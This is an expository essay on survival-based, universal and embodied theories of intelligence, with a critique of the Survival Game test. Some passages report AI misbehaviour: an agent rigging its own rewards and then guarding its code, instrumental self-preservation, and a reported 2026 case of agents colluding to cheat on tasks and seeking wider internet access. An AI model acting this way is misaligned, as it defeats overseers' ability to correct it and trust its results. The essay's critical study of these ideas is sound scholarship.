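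Ashby quotes an older and more detailed case from the zoologist Herbert Jennings, who studied *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives in a tube attached to a surface. Jennings released carmine dye particles into the water currents that bring it food. At first *Stentor* took the particles in. Then it bent to one side, usually several times. If the particles kept coming, it briefly reversed the beating of its cilia, the tiny hairs that drive the current, throwing the particles off. If they still kept coming, it contracted into its tube for about half a minute.

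Jennings found that when *Stentor* came out and met the same particles again, it contracted at once without repeating the earlier steps. It kept doing this for ten or fifteen minutes, staying inside a little longer each time, until its violent contractions broke its attachment and it swam away.

This is good evidence that a single cell can respond differently to the same stimulus depending on what just happened to it, which a simple reflex can't explain. It is weaker evidence of learning. The sequence may be inborn, and lingering irritation from the first exposure could explain why *Stentor* skipped the early steps. To rule out irritation, an experimenter would have to show that the change outlasts it and doesn't extend to unrelated stimuli. The flytrap's trace of the first touch is even more limited, since it only determines whether the trap closes at the second.

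One can therefore accept that cells and plants have cognition in Maturana's sense without calling everything they do intelligent. A survival-based theorist could reserve "intelligence" for systems that change how they regulate themselves when their existing responses fail. The kitten would then qualify, *Stentor* would be a borderline case, and tanning wouldn't count. The homeostat would also qualify, even though it isn't alive, unless the definition also required the system's existence to depend on the result.

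## A test modelled on natural selection that counts failures

The survival-based account uses adaptivity to distinguish degrees of intelligence, but it doesn't assign them numbers. In *Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (2025), Jingtao Zhan and colleagues propose a test called the Survival Game, which counts the wrong answers a system gives before it gives a right one.

### The game and its three levels

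Zhan and colleagues imagine a species whose members queue to enter a room where each faces a critical question. Anyone who answers wrongly vanishes, and the species passes as soon as one member answers correctly. A species with N members therefore passes if the number of failures, X, is smaller than N.

They make two changes so that the test applies to any system and any task. They treat X, the number of failures, as a random variable because it varies from one question to the next. They also drop N, because researchers would disagree about how many failures to allow in a task such as classifying photographs. A smaller mean and variance of X then indicate higher intelligence at a task.

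A monkey hitting keys at random would eventually type Shakespeare's works, but only by blindly running through possible texts. Zhan and colleagues treat the cost of such a search as infinite, much as we treat the sun as infinitely far away when we assume that its rays are parallel. This gives them three levels:

- **Limited:** the mean and variance of X are both infinite, so the system can't find answers by itself.
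- **Capable:** the mean is finite but the variance is infinite, so the system can find answers but is very unpredictable.
- **Autonomous:** both are finite, so the system can work without supervision.

The level depends on how quickly the probability falls as the number of failures grows. Zhan and colleagues compare the distribution of X with power laws, in which the probability of x failures is proportional to 1/x^α. The mean is finite only if α is above 2, and the variance only if α is above 3.

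The table shows this for one exponent from each level. The calculation assumes that X starts at 1 and is capped at either 100 or a million failures.

| Level | α | Mean, ceiling 100 | Mean, ceiling 1 million | Variance, ceiling 100 | Variance, ceiling 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 1.5 | 7.7 | 766 | 219 | 255 million |
| Capable | 2.5 | 1.80 | 1.95 | 10.6 | 1,486 |
| Autonomous | 3.5 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

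As the ceiling rises, the mean grows without limit if the exponent is 1.5. If the exponent is 2.5, the mean approaches about 1.95 but the variance keeps growing. If it is 3.5, both approach finite values.

### From handwritten digits to language

Zhan and colleagues have each system score every candidate answer once instead of making repeated attempts. They treat the ranking from highest to lowest score as the system's sequence of attempts. If a program is given a handwritten 9 and ranks 7 first, 4 second and 9 third, that counts as two failures.

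They started with three programs that recognise handwritten digits. A linear classifier came out at the Limited Level and a simple neural network at the Capable Level. A convolutional network, which is designed to pick out local patterns in images, came close to the Autonomous Level. Most of the harder tasks gave worse results:

| Task | Systems | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs, matching them to descriptions | Leading vision models | Limited, with exponents of about 1.7 or less for matching |
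| Text search | Keyword matching and neural models | Limited, nearly Capable at matching Wikipedia titles to articles |
| Recommending products, films, games and music | Four methods | Limited, with exponents below 1 |
| Beginner-level coding | Language models | Mostly Limited, approaching Capable |
| Primary-school arithmetic | Language models | Limited |
| Competition mathematics | Language models | Approaching Capable |
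| Factual and multiple-choice questions | Language models | Limited |
| Predicting text in various fields and nine languages | Language models | Limited |

The language models included Qwen2.5, DeepSeek-V2 and Llama 3. For answers longer than a word, Zhan and colleagues used a human-written answer as the reference. They gave the model the question and the first n words of that answer, then counted the words it ranked above the human's next word. If the human wrote "sofa" after "the cat sat on the" and the model ranked "mat", "floor" and "chair" higher, the model would have three failures, although all three words make good sentences.

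Zhan and colleagues prove that a model fails at least as many times before giving the reference answer as before giving any correct answer. If the first count has a finite mean, so does the second, which means the proof can support a good verdict on a model. It can't support a bad one, because the second count may have a finite mean even when the first doesn't. To place a model at the Limited Level, they also have to assume that the two counts are proportional, which they say they haven't verified.

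The method may also explain why, oddly, the models did better at competition mathematics than at primary-school arithmetic. In arithmetic, the model had to give the number straight after the question, whereas in competition mathematics it saw a correct human solution up to the word it had to predict. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the models can hardly add and subtract, but the two tests involved different tasks.

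A fixed ranking also can't show whether a system learns from error. Jennings's *Stentor* changed its response when the first one failed, whereas a ranking sets every later "attempt" before the first has failed. *Playing With AI* (2026) reports that language models playing the text adventure game Zork completed about 10 per cent of it on average and often repeated actions that had already failed. The Survival Game can't detect this weakness, because no answer appears twice in a ranking.

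### Infinite averages from finite lists

With only ten digits to choose from, a digit classifier can fail at most nine times before reaching the right one, and random guessing without repeats would average 4.5 failures. Yet Zhan and colleagues place the linear classifier at a level defined by an infinite mean. Treating a search as infinite is reasonable when it covers all possible texts, but not when it covers ten digits.

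The recommendation results raise a further problem. If α is 1 or less, the probabilities in a power law with no upper limit add up to infinity instead of 1, so no such distribution exists. An exponent below 1 can therefore describe only part of a finite list.

Zhan and colleagues estimate exponents for language models of different sizes by fitting a line to failure counts between 10 and 100, where it fits almost perfectly. The data bend below 10 and scatter above 100. But whether the mean and variance are finite depends entirely on the distribution far beyond 100. For example, a distribution could follow an exponent of 1.7 up to 1,000 failures and then fall off exponentially. In the fitted range it would look the same as one that kept that exponent forever, but its mean and variance would both be finite.

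A low failure count does not prove intelligence. Zhan and colleagues infer from a finite count that the system must have ruled out many possibilities in advance. However, *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) reports that unintelligent strategies work on all 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, the interactive test from Chollet's foundation. In five of them, a single button press is enough, without looking at the screen.

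### Other explanations of the power law

Zhan and colleagues attribute their curves to *criticality*, the tendency of some systems to change drastically after a tiny disturbance. Their model is a sandpile, where adding a grain usually does little but sometimes starts an avalanche. The sizes of the simulated avalanches follow a power law. They argue that human tasks are similar, since a small change in a legal case can turn a guilty verdict into an acquittal. A system that has only memorised old cases must then search a long way for the new answer. They conclude that current AI doesn't understand the mechanisms behind its tasks.

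The resemblance between the curves is weak evidence for this, because power laws have many causes. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied a related pattern in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, using repeated independent attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially as k grows, and they confirmed this on individual problems. The average failure rate over many problems can still follow a power law if enough of them have p close to zero.

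Suppose p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model solves half the problems at the first attempt and 99 per cent within 99 attempts. The chance of exactly k failures is 1/((k + 1)(k + 2)), which falls like 1/k², so the mean is infinite and the model is at the Limited Level. If we remove the hardest 1 per cent of problems, those with p below 0.01, the mean drops to about 3.7 and the variance is also finite, which puts the same model at the Autonomous Level.

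Random typing also produces a power law. *The exact power law and Pascal pyramid* (2016) considers words typed on 27 equally likely keys, one of which ends the word. The probability of a word falls roughly as a power of its rank, with an exponent just over 1. The best possible predictor can only rank the words from most to least probable, so its failure counts follow the same law. This puts it at the Limited Level, even though it uses a complete description of the mechanism. A low level can therefore come from unpredictable material as well as from poor understanding, which matters for the tests on recommendations and writing.

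Experiments with real attempts support the claim that heavy tails are common. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) report that on tasks where a program can check each answer, the share of problems unsolved after k attempts commonly falls as a power of k, with an exponent between 0 and 1. This range corresponds to an α between 1 and 2 in the Survival Game, which is the Limited Level.

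Meir and colleagues also show that the mean depends on how the model divides its attempts among the problems. Their method tries each problem once, moves on if the answer is wrong, and returns to the unsolved problems later. In a large enough pool, the mean number of attempts per solved problem is then always finite, and in the example with evenly spread chances it is two. The method doesn't make the model better at any problem or remove the hard ones, and a species facing a predator can't postpone its response.

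### The extrapolation to 10^26 parameters

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model. Zhan and colleagues plotted α against the number of parameters for Qwen2.5 models, using logarithmic scales on both axes, and drew a straight line through the points. They extended the line until α reached 3, which happened at about 10^18 parameters for mathematics, law and coding, 10^21 for factual questions and academic writing, and 10^26 for predicting general English text from the internet.

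The models ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, a factor of 144. Extending the line from 72 billion to 10^26 parameters covers a further factor of about 10^15, so small errors in the slope greatly change the projected size. A line through the same 72-billion-parameter point but a quarter steeper would reach 3 at about 10^23 parameters, a thousandth of the size. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that in several tasks the larger models already fall below the line. They call their assumption optimistic because it relies on better training methods to bring future models back up to the line.

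The hardware figure is the cost of the H100 chips needed just to load the largest model:

1. At four bytes per parameter, 10^26 parameters take up 4 × 10^26 bytes.
2. An H100 holds 80 billion bytes, so the model needs 5 × 10^15 chips.
3. At $30,000 each, they cost $1.5 × 10^20.
4. Apple was worth $3.7 trillion in February 2025, so the chips would cost about 40 million times as much.

The arithmetic is correct, and storing each parameter in one byte would still leave a factor of 10 million. The 70-year forecast also follows from its assumptions. Growing from a trillion parameters to 10^26 takes about 46.5 doublings, and Zhan and colleagues allow 18 months for each. The same calculation gives 45 years for 10^21 parameters, slightly more than their "about 40". But these calculations only convert the extrapolated number into money and time, so they are no more reliable than the extrapolation.

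### What has happened since

The language models in the study date from 2024 or earlier. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) reports that newer models, trained partly by trial and error, have solved many mathematical problems that had been open for decades. In one case, ChatGPT supplied the main idea for solving a 60-year-old problem posed by Paul Erdős, and mathematicians verified the solution.

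Zhan and colleagues partly anticipated this. They argued that learning by trial and error is impractical when the mean number of failures is infinite, but that it had begun to work in mathematics and coding because models were nearing the Capable Level there. The successes show that a model can be very useful long before Zhan and colleagues expect it to reach the Autonomous Level. They don't refute the forecast of 30 years for that level in mathematics, because a list of solved problems omits the failures.

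Recent models still have trouble with reliability. *Bank-World* (2026) gave them eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. In one setting, the most consistent of four models fully succeeded on every attempt at eight tasks and on no attempt at five. Eight attempts are far too few to estimate the tail of the distribution of failure counts, so these results don't place the models at any of the test's levels.

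No one seems to have published a rerun of the Survival Game on newer models. Anyone attempting this would first have to decide what counts as a failed attempt, because these models can try and reject several ideas in their private reasoning before they answer, and counting only final answers would leave out those failures.

### Whether the game measures survival

Nothing in the Survival Game maintains itself, as an autopoietic system does, or acts to stay within safe limits, as an adaptive one does. An image classifier that ranks the right label last is unharmed. Even in the thought experiment, X would be the same if those who answered wrongly went home instead of dying. The game also leaves out inheritance, which natural selection requires, because nobody in the queue descends from a survivor.

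The final measure leaves out N, the number of members in a species, which was the only part of the game that concerned survival. Suppose species A always fails 900 times before it finds an answer, while species B succeeds immediately on 99 per cent of questions but fails 10,000 times on the rest. B has a lower mean than A, 100 failures against 900, but B's variance is huge and A's is zero. Zhan and colleagues give no rule for choosing between a lower mean and a lower variance. Which species survives depends on N. If each has 1,000 members and recovers fully between questions, A always survives, while B has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 100 questions. If each has 500 members, A dies out at the first question.

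Zhan and colleagues also call their test objective, unlike earlier tests, which they say relied on human standards, favoured tasks and arbitrary pass marks. The claim is fair for the pass marks, since the mean and variance become finite at exponents 2 and 3, and nobody picked those values to suit a particular system. But using the mean and variance is still a choice, and so is the range used for the fit.

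The other two complaints also apply to the Survival Game. Zhan and colleagues leave the researcher to choose the task and the questions, and the hardest 1 per cent of questions can determine the level. In most of their experiments, the right answer is whatever a person wrote, bought or labelled. Their requirement for general intelligence, the Autonomous Level in at least every basic human task, is also a human standard.

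## Cases where survival and success at goals come apart

Survival and success at goals usually occur together. An animal that finds food and avoids predators stays alive and achieves its goals, so its behaviour doesn't show whether survival is the source of those goals or only one of them. Cases where an agent survives but fails at its goals, or achieves them but dies, are more informative.

The table applies the three accounts to five such cases. Supporters of the accounts have discussed only some of these cases, so several verdicts are inferences from the definitions.

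| Case | Universal account | Embodied account | Survival-based account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Very low, because it succeeds in few environments | Limited skill in its own surroundings | Intelligent, because it keeps itself alive |
| Chess program | Very low, because chess is one environment with a small weight | Not intelligent, because it has no body to cope with | The intelligence belongs to the programmers |
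| Language model | Possibly high, depending on its range of tasks | Doubtful, because it learnt from text instead of acting | The intelligence belongs to its makers and users |
| Robot that recharges itself | Depends on what else it can do | Some, because body and controller work together | Disputed |
| Person who dies for a cause | Can be high, since one death barely affects the total | Can be high, since skill doesn't require survival | The final act counts against it, unless it saves others |

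Legg and Hutter explain that tests of animal intelligence are hard to check. A child's IQ score can be compared with later school results, but there is no obvious equivalent for a rat. They note that measuring intelligence by number of offspring might rank bacteria above everything else.

Survival-based theorists disagree about the robot. Its behaviour is adaptive by Ashby's definition, because it keeps its battery charge within limits. Bruiger also requires the robot to produce itself, which he thinks no robot does yet. He adds that each of an animal's cells maintains itself, whereas even a self-repairing machine might consist of parts that can't.

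The person who dies for a cause is the hardest case for the survival-based account. Bruiger writes that an organism's purposes mainly concern its own well-being or that of its kind. This covers a parent who dies saving a child, but not obviously someone who starves to death on hunger strike for a principle. He also grants that a conscious person's tasks need not be the same as the biological organism's. If so, some goals don't serve survival, and planning a long hunger strike can take as much intelligence as finding food.

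### The ten-dollar-note game

Legg and Hutter describe a game in which intelligence gets a player killed. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks, "Yes or no?" The questioner hands over the note if the player says yes and keeps it if the player says no. An intelligent player may try both answers a few times but will soon say yes every time. In round 13, however, the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. A very dim player who hasn't noticed the connection between the answers and the money may happen to say no and live.

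Legg and Hutter conclude that "yes" was still the most intelligent answer given what the player knew, although it wasn't the most successful, so they want their measure to reward Occam's razor on average, not in every case.

Saying yes in round 13 is a mistake even for someone who cares only about money, because it forfeits the last seven notes. But the dim player, who answers at random and happens to say no in round 13, may not end up richer. That player collects $95 on average, while someone who says yes from the start has $120 when the questioner fires. The dim player does better only if being alive has value beyond the money.

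The universal measure scores a policy over many games, most of which involve no gun. The table compares two policies in this game and in an ordinary version of it.

| Policy | Ordinary game | Game with the gun |
|---|---|---|
| Always say yes | $200 | $120 |
| Say yes except in round 13 | $190 | $190 |

Always saying yes earns $10 more in the ordinary game and $70 less in the game with the gun. The gun rule makes that game's program longer, and each extra bit halves the game's weight. If the rule adds at least three bits, always saying yes has the higher weighted total over the two games. The rule has to specify round 13, which should take more than three bits on any ordinary reference machine, though an unusual machine could reverse the result.

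If the player's life also counts and is worth $1 million, always saying yes is the better policy only when the rule adds at least 17 bits of complexity. But a sensible player need not say no in round 13, because in an equally complex game, the questioner shoots anyone who says *no* in that round. Without evidence of which game is being played, the two dangers roughly cancel out.

One lucky outcome doesn't show an ability to survive, even though defining intelligence as that ability seems, taken literally, to favour the dim player. Di Paolo's idea of adaptivity explains why luck isn't enough. The dim player said no without detecting any danger, so the answer wasn't a response to it. A survival-based theorist can agree with Legg and Hutter on this point.

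They are more likely to disagree about a third player, who distrusts strangers handing out money and walks away. This player earns nothing in either game, so the decision adds nothing to its score on the universal measure unless the rewards include staying alive. A survival-based theorist may consider walking away the most intelligent move. An embodied theorist would probably object that the game gives the player only the words and the notes, when a person in the room could also notice a bulge in the questioner's jacket or a hand moving towards it.

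### Whose goals they are

A guided missile corrects its course towards a target and destroys itself on arrival. It seeks a goal, but Bruiger doesn't count it as an agent, because the goal belongs to the people who built and launched it. He argues, as he does about food and reward, that outcomes matter only to a system that depends on its surroundings to survive, so only such a system has goals of its own.

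In Bruiger's view, an animal taking an intelligence test may be fitting the puzzle into its own goals, while the tester thinks the object is to solve it. A rat in a maze, for example, wants the food at the end. Similarly, he argues that however devoted a slave is to a master, the slave's own goal is to live. He suspects that the ideal of a universal machine that accepts any goal but has none of its own may be a contradiction in terms.

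Bruiger's argument depends on the claim that nothing matters to a system whose existence isn't at stake. Needing food explains why food matters to an animal, but it doesn't follow that only such needs can make an outcome matter. A hunger striker cares enough about the outcome of a protest to give up food for it.

Ma and Narayanan reject the link between survival and intelligence. They describe survival as just a difficult, long-running goal in a changing world. They argue that keeping a body within its limits requires intelligence because the task is hard, so an equally hard set of goals in a rich enough digital environment should require it too. They also consider the ability to create new goals a feature of human intelligence, not of intelligence in general. An uncaring program that only follows instructions could therefore be intelligent if it achieves its goals effectively.

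Ma and Narayanan give the example of a language model on a server whose human partner tells it to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. It can sell code, build small software tools, compare what each method earns and expand the best ones. The human may carry out its instructions but can't supply ideas. Ma and Narayanan assume that computing power and energy cost the program practically nothing, so it could earn nothing all year and still keep running. Bruiger would say that the money could matter to the program only if it needed the money to keep running, and this assumption removes that need.

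Ma and Narayanan have a good answer to the claim that survival is the only task hard enough to require intelligence. They don't show that the program has its own goals, but intelligence may not require them. Suppose an employer tells a translator to translate a contract that the translator doesn't care about. The translator still uses their own skill to achieve the employer's goal. Bruiger could reply that the translator needs to earn a living, but that need only explains why the translator does the work, not why the translation is good.

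As mentioned earlier, Legg and Hutter concede that a separate goal system would be more accurate, which helps to keep the two questions separate. One could then ask where that system is. A dog's is largely in its own body, while the missile's is in the minds of the people who launched it. Υ would still give two agents with the same policy the same score, so on the universal account it makes no difference to intelligence who owns the goals.

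### How death works in AIXI

AIXI is outside its environment, so nothing can physically destroy it. However, its probabilities for what comes next can add up to less than 1, because some of the programs it uses as hypotheses stop producing output and no general method can identify them all in advance. The missing probability can be interpreted as the chance of something like death.

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) consider an agent whose probabilities for its next observation add up to less than 1, and interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. If the agent gives one observation a probability of 60 per cent and the only other possible observation 30 per cent, its estimated chance of dying is the remaining 10 per cent. A dead agent receives no more observations, and it can't act again because its policy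 specifies actions only for histories that end in an observation.

Martin and colleagues prove that a reward-maximising agent treats death exactly like a permanent state with a reward of 0. The agent doesn't have to be programmed to do this, because it adds up rewards only over futures in which it still receives them, so a future without rewards adds nothing to the total.

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives an example in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The risky action gives a reward of 2, but half the time it ends the interaction before the reward arrives. The reward in round t is multiplied by 2^(−t). Always choosing the safe action is therefore worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1. Always choosing the risky action has an expected value of 2/3, because the agent gets each reward only if it has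 survived every round so far.

Now subtract the same amount from every reward:

| Amount subtracted | Always safe | Always risky | Always risky, if nothing could kill the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 3 | −2 | −1/3 | −1 |

If nothing could kill the agent, the risky policy would always be worth 1 more than the safe one. Subtracting a constant from the rewards would then not change the agent's choice, as is normal in reinforcement learning. When the agent can die, the subtraction lowers the rewards it gets while alive but not the 0 it gets after death. In this example, subtracting more than 0.5 makes the risky policy better.

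Martin and colleagues prove that if rewards are never negative, an agent that already knows its environment avoids any action that is certain to kill it at once, provided some other action has a value above 0. They also prove that if all rewards are negative, such an agent takes a fatal action whenever one is available. Death is the worst possible outcome when rewards have the usual range from 0 to 1, and the best when they range from −1 to 0. In the range from −1 to 1 that Alexander and Hutter use, death is better than a life of punishment but worse than a life of reward. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest designing agents that end their own existence once they become capable enough to threaten people, but warn that such agents would also be dangerous.

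In this model, survival has no value of its own. Whether the agent acts to preserve itself depends on where someone set the zero point of the reward scale. A survival-based theorist might take this as proof that AIXI has no real stake in living, but it also shows that an agent can pursue goals with great skill without deriving them from survival.

An agent that has to learn about its environment also can't learn from its own death. Suppose AIXI considers two hypotheses that differ only in that one includes a 10 per cent risk of death each round. Each round it survives multiplies the odds of the dangerous hypothesis by 0.9, so after 20 rounds they are about an eighth of their original value. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the risk on the path it takes approaches zero even if the risk is real. AIXI may still believe that other actions, such as walking off a cliff, are fatal,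 and nothing changes that belief if it never takes them.

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter argue that the missing probability may represent ignorance rather than a chance of death, since a program that stops producing output may only have failed to predict what comes next. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They also prove that AIXI's usual way of valuing the future is compatible with the ignorance reading, so AIXI's behaviour alone doesn't show that it has a concept of death.

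### Why almost any goal makes survival useful

Bruiger derives goals from survival, but a system's goals can also give it a reason to survive. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves unless something counteracted the tendency. Stuart Russell's example is a machine told to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if it no longer exists, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if nobody programmed it to.

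Both views predict that capable systems will usually protect themselves, so ordinary self-protection is no evidence for one over the other. The missile case distinguishes them because the missile can achieve its goal only by destroying itself. Omohundro's argument applies best to goals that take a long time or have no end. The coffee machine has a reason to survive until it delivers the coffee, but none afterwards unless it has another task. Russell and his collaborators showed that a machine that is unsure what people want can have a reason to let them switch it off, because their decision is evidence of what they want.

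Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* describes an agent for which survival becomes almost the whole goal. The agent has a *delusion box*, which can change its observations and rewards before it receives them. An agent that seeks reward will program the box to always show the maximum reward. It will do this once it believes the box exists with probability greater than 1/(2 − r), if not sooner, where r is the average reward it expects without the box. If r is 0.5, this threshold is two-thirds. Legg and Hutter refused to let an agent control its own rewards because of the same problem.

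Ring and Orseau then let the environment change the agent's code. With the box running, the agent's original goal is trivial because it already has the maximum reward, and it can lose only the code that keeps the box running. They consider a simple case in which the environment can replace the agent's code only with a program that sets the box to 0. The reward-seeking agent then gets a reward of 1 exactly as long as its original code survives, so its best policy is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to survive. They argue this for an agent that already knows its environment, and expect a learning agent to eventually behave the same way.

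An agent that aims only at survival may also stop learning. In one of Ring and Orseau's environments, a certain action deletes the agent's code for one step. Once the agent considers this likely enough, it never tries the action again, so it never finds out whether the action later becomes harmless.

Constant exploration can be fatal. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider agents that are certain to approach the best performance still available to them in every computable environment. To guarantee this, an agent has to keep trying everything, including things that might destroy it. If an action carries a 1 per cent risk of death, an agent that tries it 500 times has less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving.

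Cohen and colleagues prove that if the true environment offers no way to earn close to the maximum reward forever, the agent will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or eventually lose any real chance of getting itself destroyed. They call the second outcome incapacitation, since a capable agent in the real world normally could destroy itself. The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, which doesn't explore enough to meet the theorem's standard of success. They propose an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor and is guaranteed only to do at least as well as the mentor in the long run.

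Experiments have not settled whether language models put survival ahead of an assigned goal. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put models into a simulated world and told them to fetch treasure from the north. They followed the instruction less often when the route crossed a lethal poison zone. The paper calls this a genuine survival instinct, but an agent that cared only about the treasure would also have no reason to set out if it expected to die before reaching it. The models may also have been imitating characters in stories. Adding a sentence telling them they were players in a simulation game changed their behaviour markedly, though the effect differed between models.

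During tests at OpenAI in July 2026, more than a thousand AI agents cooperated to cheat on tasks that they couldn't solve legitimately. According to an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, some agents sacrificed their own working environments to pass data to others. They also worked to get better internet access, which would have been useful for many purposes. This behaviour fits Omohundro's argument better than the idea that an agent's own survival comes first. However, it is uncertain whether losing one environment resembles death for an agent when copies of the same model keep running elsewhere.

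### Whether intelligence helps organisms survive

If intelligence exists for survival, having more of it should usually help an organism survive, and there is some evidence that it does in people. Bruiger quotes a 2017 paper in which Judith Burkart, Michèle Schubiger and Carel van Schaik write that *g* predicts health and survival as well as school achievement and job performance. The link with survival may be indirect, since people with higher scores may earn more, and poor health in childhood could both lower scores and shorten lives. Even if intelligence does prolong life directly, we would also expect a general ability to help with school, work and health if survival were one goal among many.

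In people, *g* also correlates with brain size, so brain size could serve as a substitute for intelligence when comparing species. But a correlation between brain size and survival across species could have two explanations. A larger brain may help animals adapt and so live longer. Or, as Bruiger notes, drawing on the same paper, only species that already survive well may have the opportunity to evolve a larger brain, and heavy predation would prevent it. A better test would compare related species after a sudden change in their surroundings, because Bruiger expects general intelligence to help most in unstable conditions.

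Individuals can also be good at surviving when their species is not. Suppose a large-brained species has long-lived adults but raises its young slowly, so its population can grow by only 2 per cent a year. A small-brained species whose adults die young can grow by 20 per cent. If a drought kills half of each population, the small-brained species recovers in about four years and the large-brained one in about 35. A second drought before the large-brained species recovers could wipe it out, even though its members are better at staying alive. Anyone who defines intelligence by survival therefore has to say whether they mean the survival of the individual or of the species.

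## Evidence on whether intelligence needs a body

Brooks's robot Allen had a body but nothing at stake in its own survival, so arguments about survival don't settle whether intelligence needs a body. People who say that it does may be making any of three claims:

- A system can *acquire* intelligence only by acting through a body.
- A system can *have* intelligence only while it has a body.
- A system without a body may be intelligent, but it can't have the *human kind* of intelligence.

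If someone becomes paralysed at forty and continues to prove theorems, this is consistent with the claim that acquiring intelligence requires a body. It is evidence against the claim that having intelligence requires bodily movement, though an embodied theorist can reply that this person still has a living body that breathes and feels.

### Grounding without a body

Ma and Narayanan deny that a system needs a body either to acquire intelligence or to have it. They argue that it needs *grounding*, a consistent, causal link between its symbols and things outside the symbol system. They looked at five definitions of intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's and Chollet's, and concluded that any agent with four capacities would meet all five:

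1. **Motivation.** An agent must rank some states as better than others. Patterns among symbols provide no ranking, so it has to come from outside, for example from people who rate a language model's answers.
2. **Prediction.** This requires neither grounding nor a body, since language models predict text very well from statistics alone.
3. **Understanding causes.** The agent has to act and observe what changes. Its surroundings must follow consistent rules, but they can be digital.
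4. **Learning from experience.** The agent needs a ranking of states and a way to reach better ones. Programs without bodies have learnt chess and Go by trial and error and now play better than any human.

Ma and Narayanan conclude that intelligence requires grounding but not a body. None of the four properties they consider requires a body, and all except prediction require grounding.

To show that a body is unnecessary, Ma and Narayanan need only show that the four capacities suffice for intelligence and that something without a body could have them all. To show that grounding is necessary, they also have to rule out intelligence without motivation, causal understanding or learning. They say that prediction alone satisfies none of the five definitions. This is doubtful for Legg and Hutter's definition, because an enormous look-up table could score very high on their measure without having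 learnt anything.

Researchers also disagree about what grounding involves. *Language writ large* treats it as the sensorimotor capacity that lets people connect words to things in the world, and concludes that language models lack it completely. *Issues in Grounded Cognition and How to Solve Them* points out that theories of grounded cognition don't limit grounding to the body, because the situation and regularities in the environment, such as the downward pull of gravity, also shape concepts. Ma and Narayanan take no side on whether text alone can ground meaning, because their argument doesn't depend on the answer.

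Ma and Narayanan use the sampling theorem to answer the common objection that digital surroundings carry too little information to replace the physical world. The theorem states that regular samples capture a continuous signal completely if there are more than two for each cycle of its highest frequency. People hear up to about 20,000 cycles per second, so slightly more than 40,000 samples per second can capture everything they hear. This answers the objection for recording, but a listener can't find out where a recorded sound came from by turning their head, so an agent also needs surroundings that respond to it.

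Ma and Narayanan concede that such surroundings are hard to build, and they expect artificial intelligence to arise first in embodied systems. They also say a body may be the only practical way to learn how physical objects behave, though they don't consider that knowledge necessary for intelligence. Their argument is therefore consistent with the weaker claim that a body is the easiest way to acquire intelligence.

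### What counts as a body

Ma and Narayanan define embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world. A computer also takes up space, so they add that the agent is the computation, which could run on different hardware with the same result.

This reply applies equally to the Cornell walking robot, since the 68 lines of code that control it could run on a different chip. If the agent is only the code, the robot's agent has no body either, but if the agent includes the machine, a chatbot and its server have a body. The definition also conflicts with Ma and Narayanan's own introduction, where they speak of "virtual" embodiment in simulated worlds, because a simulated body isn't present anywhere in physical space.

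Fellous and colleagues hypothesise that general intelligence requires embodiment, which they define more broadly. Under their definition, an embodied system may be physical, biological or simulated. It is autonomous, senses and acts on its surroundings, and keeps its identity over time. They add that it generally has a body with a shape and physical constraints. The table applies both definitions to four cases.

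| System | Embodied for Ma and Narayanan? | Embodied for Fellous and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that only predicts text | No | No |
| Language model that acts on the internet and keeps its own files | No | Unclear, because it gets feedback but has no bodily shape |
| Simulated animal in a simulated world | No by their definition, though "virtual" embodiment would include it | Yes |
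| Walking robot | Yes, if the machine is part of the agent | Yes |

The two papers therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A simulated animal could satisfy both, and their dispute is about the agent on the internet. In Ma and Narayanan's money-earning example, a person transfers funds for the agent and gets it past checks designed to keep programs out. Someone who thinks intelligence needs a body can object that the agent relies on that person's body for these steps.

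Fellous and colleagues argue that the only agents everyone agrees are intelligent have bodies, and that the complex behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees is continuous with our own. But those agents are also all alive and made of cells, so the pattern doesn't show that the body is the important feature. Fellous and colleagues describe intelligence broadly as adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce, which excludes anything that isn't an organism by definition.

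They suggest that a body may turn simulated general intelligence, which language models may already show, into actual general intelligence, but they give no test for telling the two apart. Their list of crucial features is more useful: short-term adaptation, learning and memory, and the ability to reorganise one's own control systems over time. They note that language models learn during a long initial training period and don't update their weights in use. Researchers could give a model lasting memory and continual learning but no body, and see whether it still fell short.

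### Held and Hein's kittens

Held and Hein's experiment with walking and riding kittens, described earlier, bears on whether animals need to move to acquire abilities. In one test, only the walkers could tell a shallow edge from an apparent drop. *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) reviews the experiments that followed.

In a later experiment, each kitten used one eye while walking and the other while riding. It passed the tests with the eye it had used while walking and failed with the other. General timidity can't explain the failures, because the same kitten passed with its other eye. Held found a similar effect in people who wore prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. They learnt to correct for the shift when they moved their own hand, but not when an experimenter moved it.

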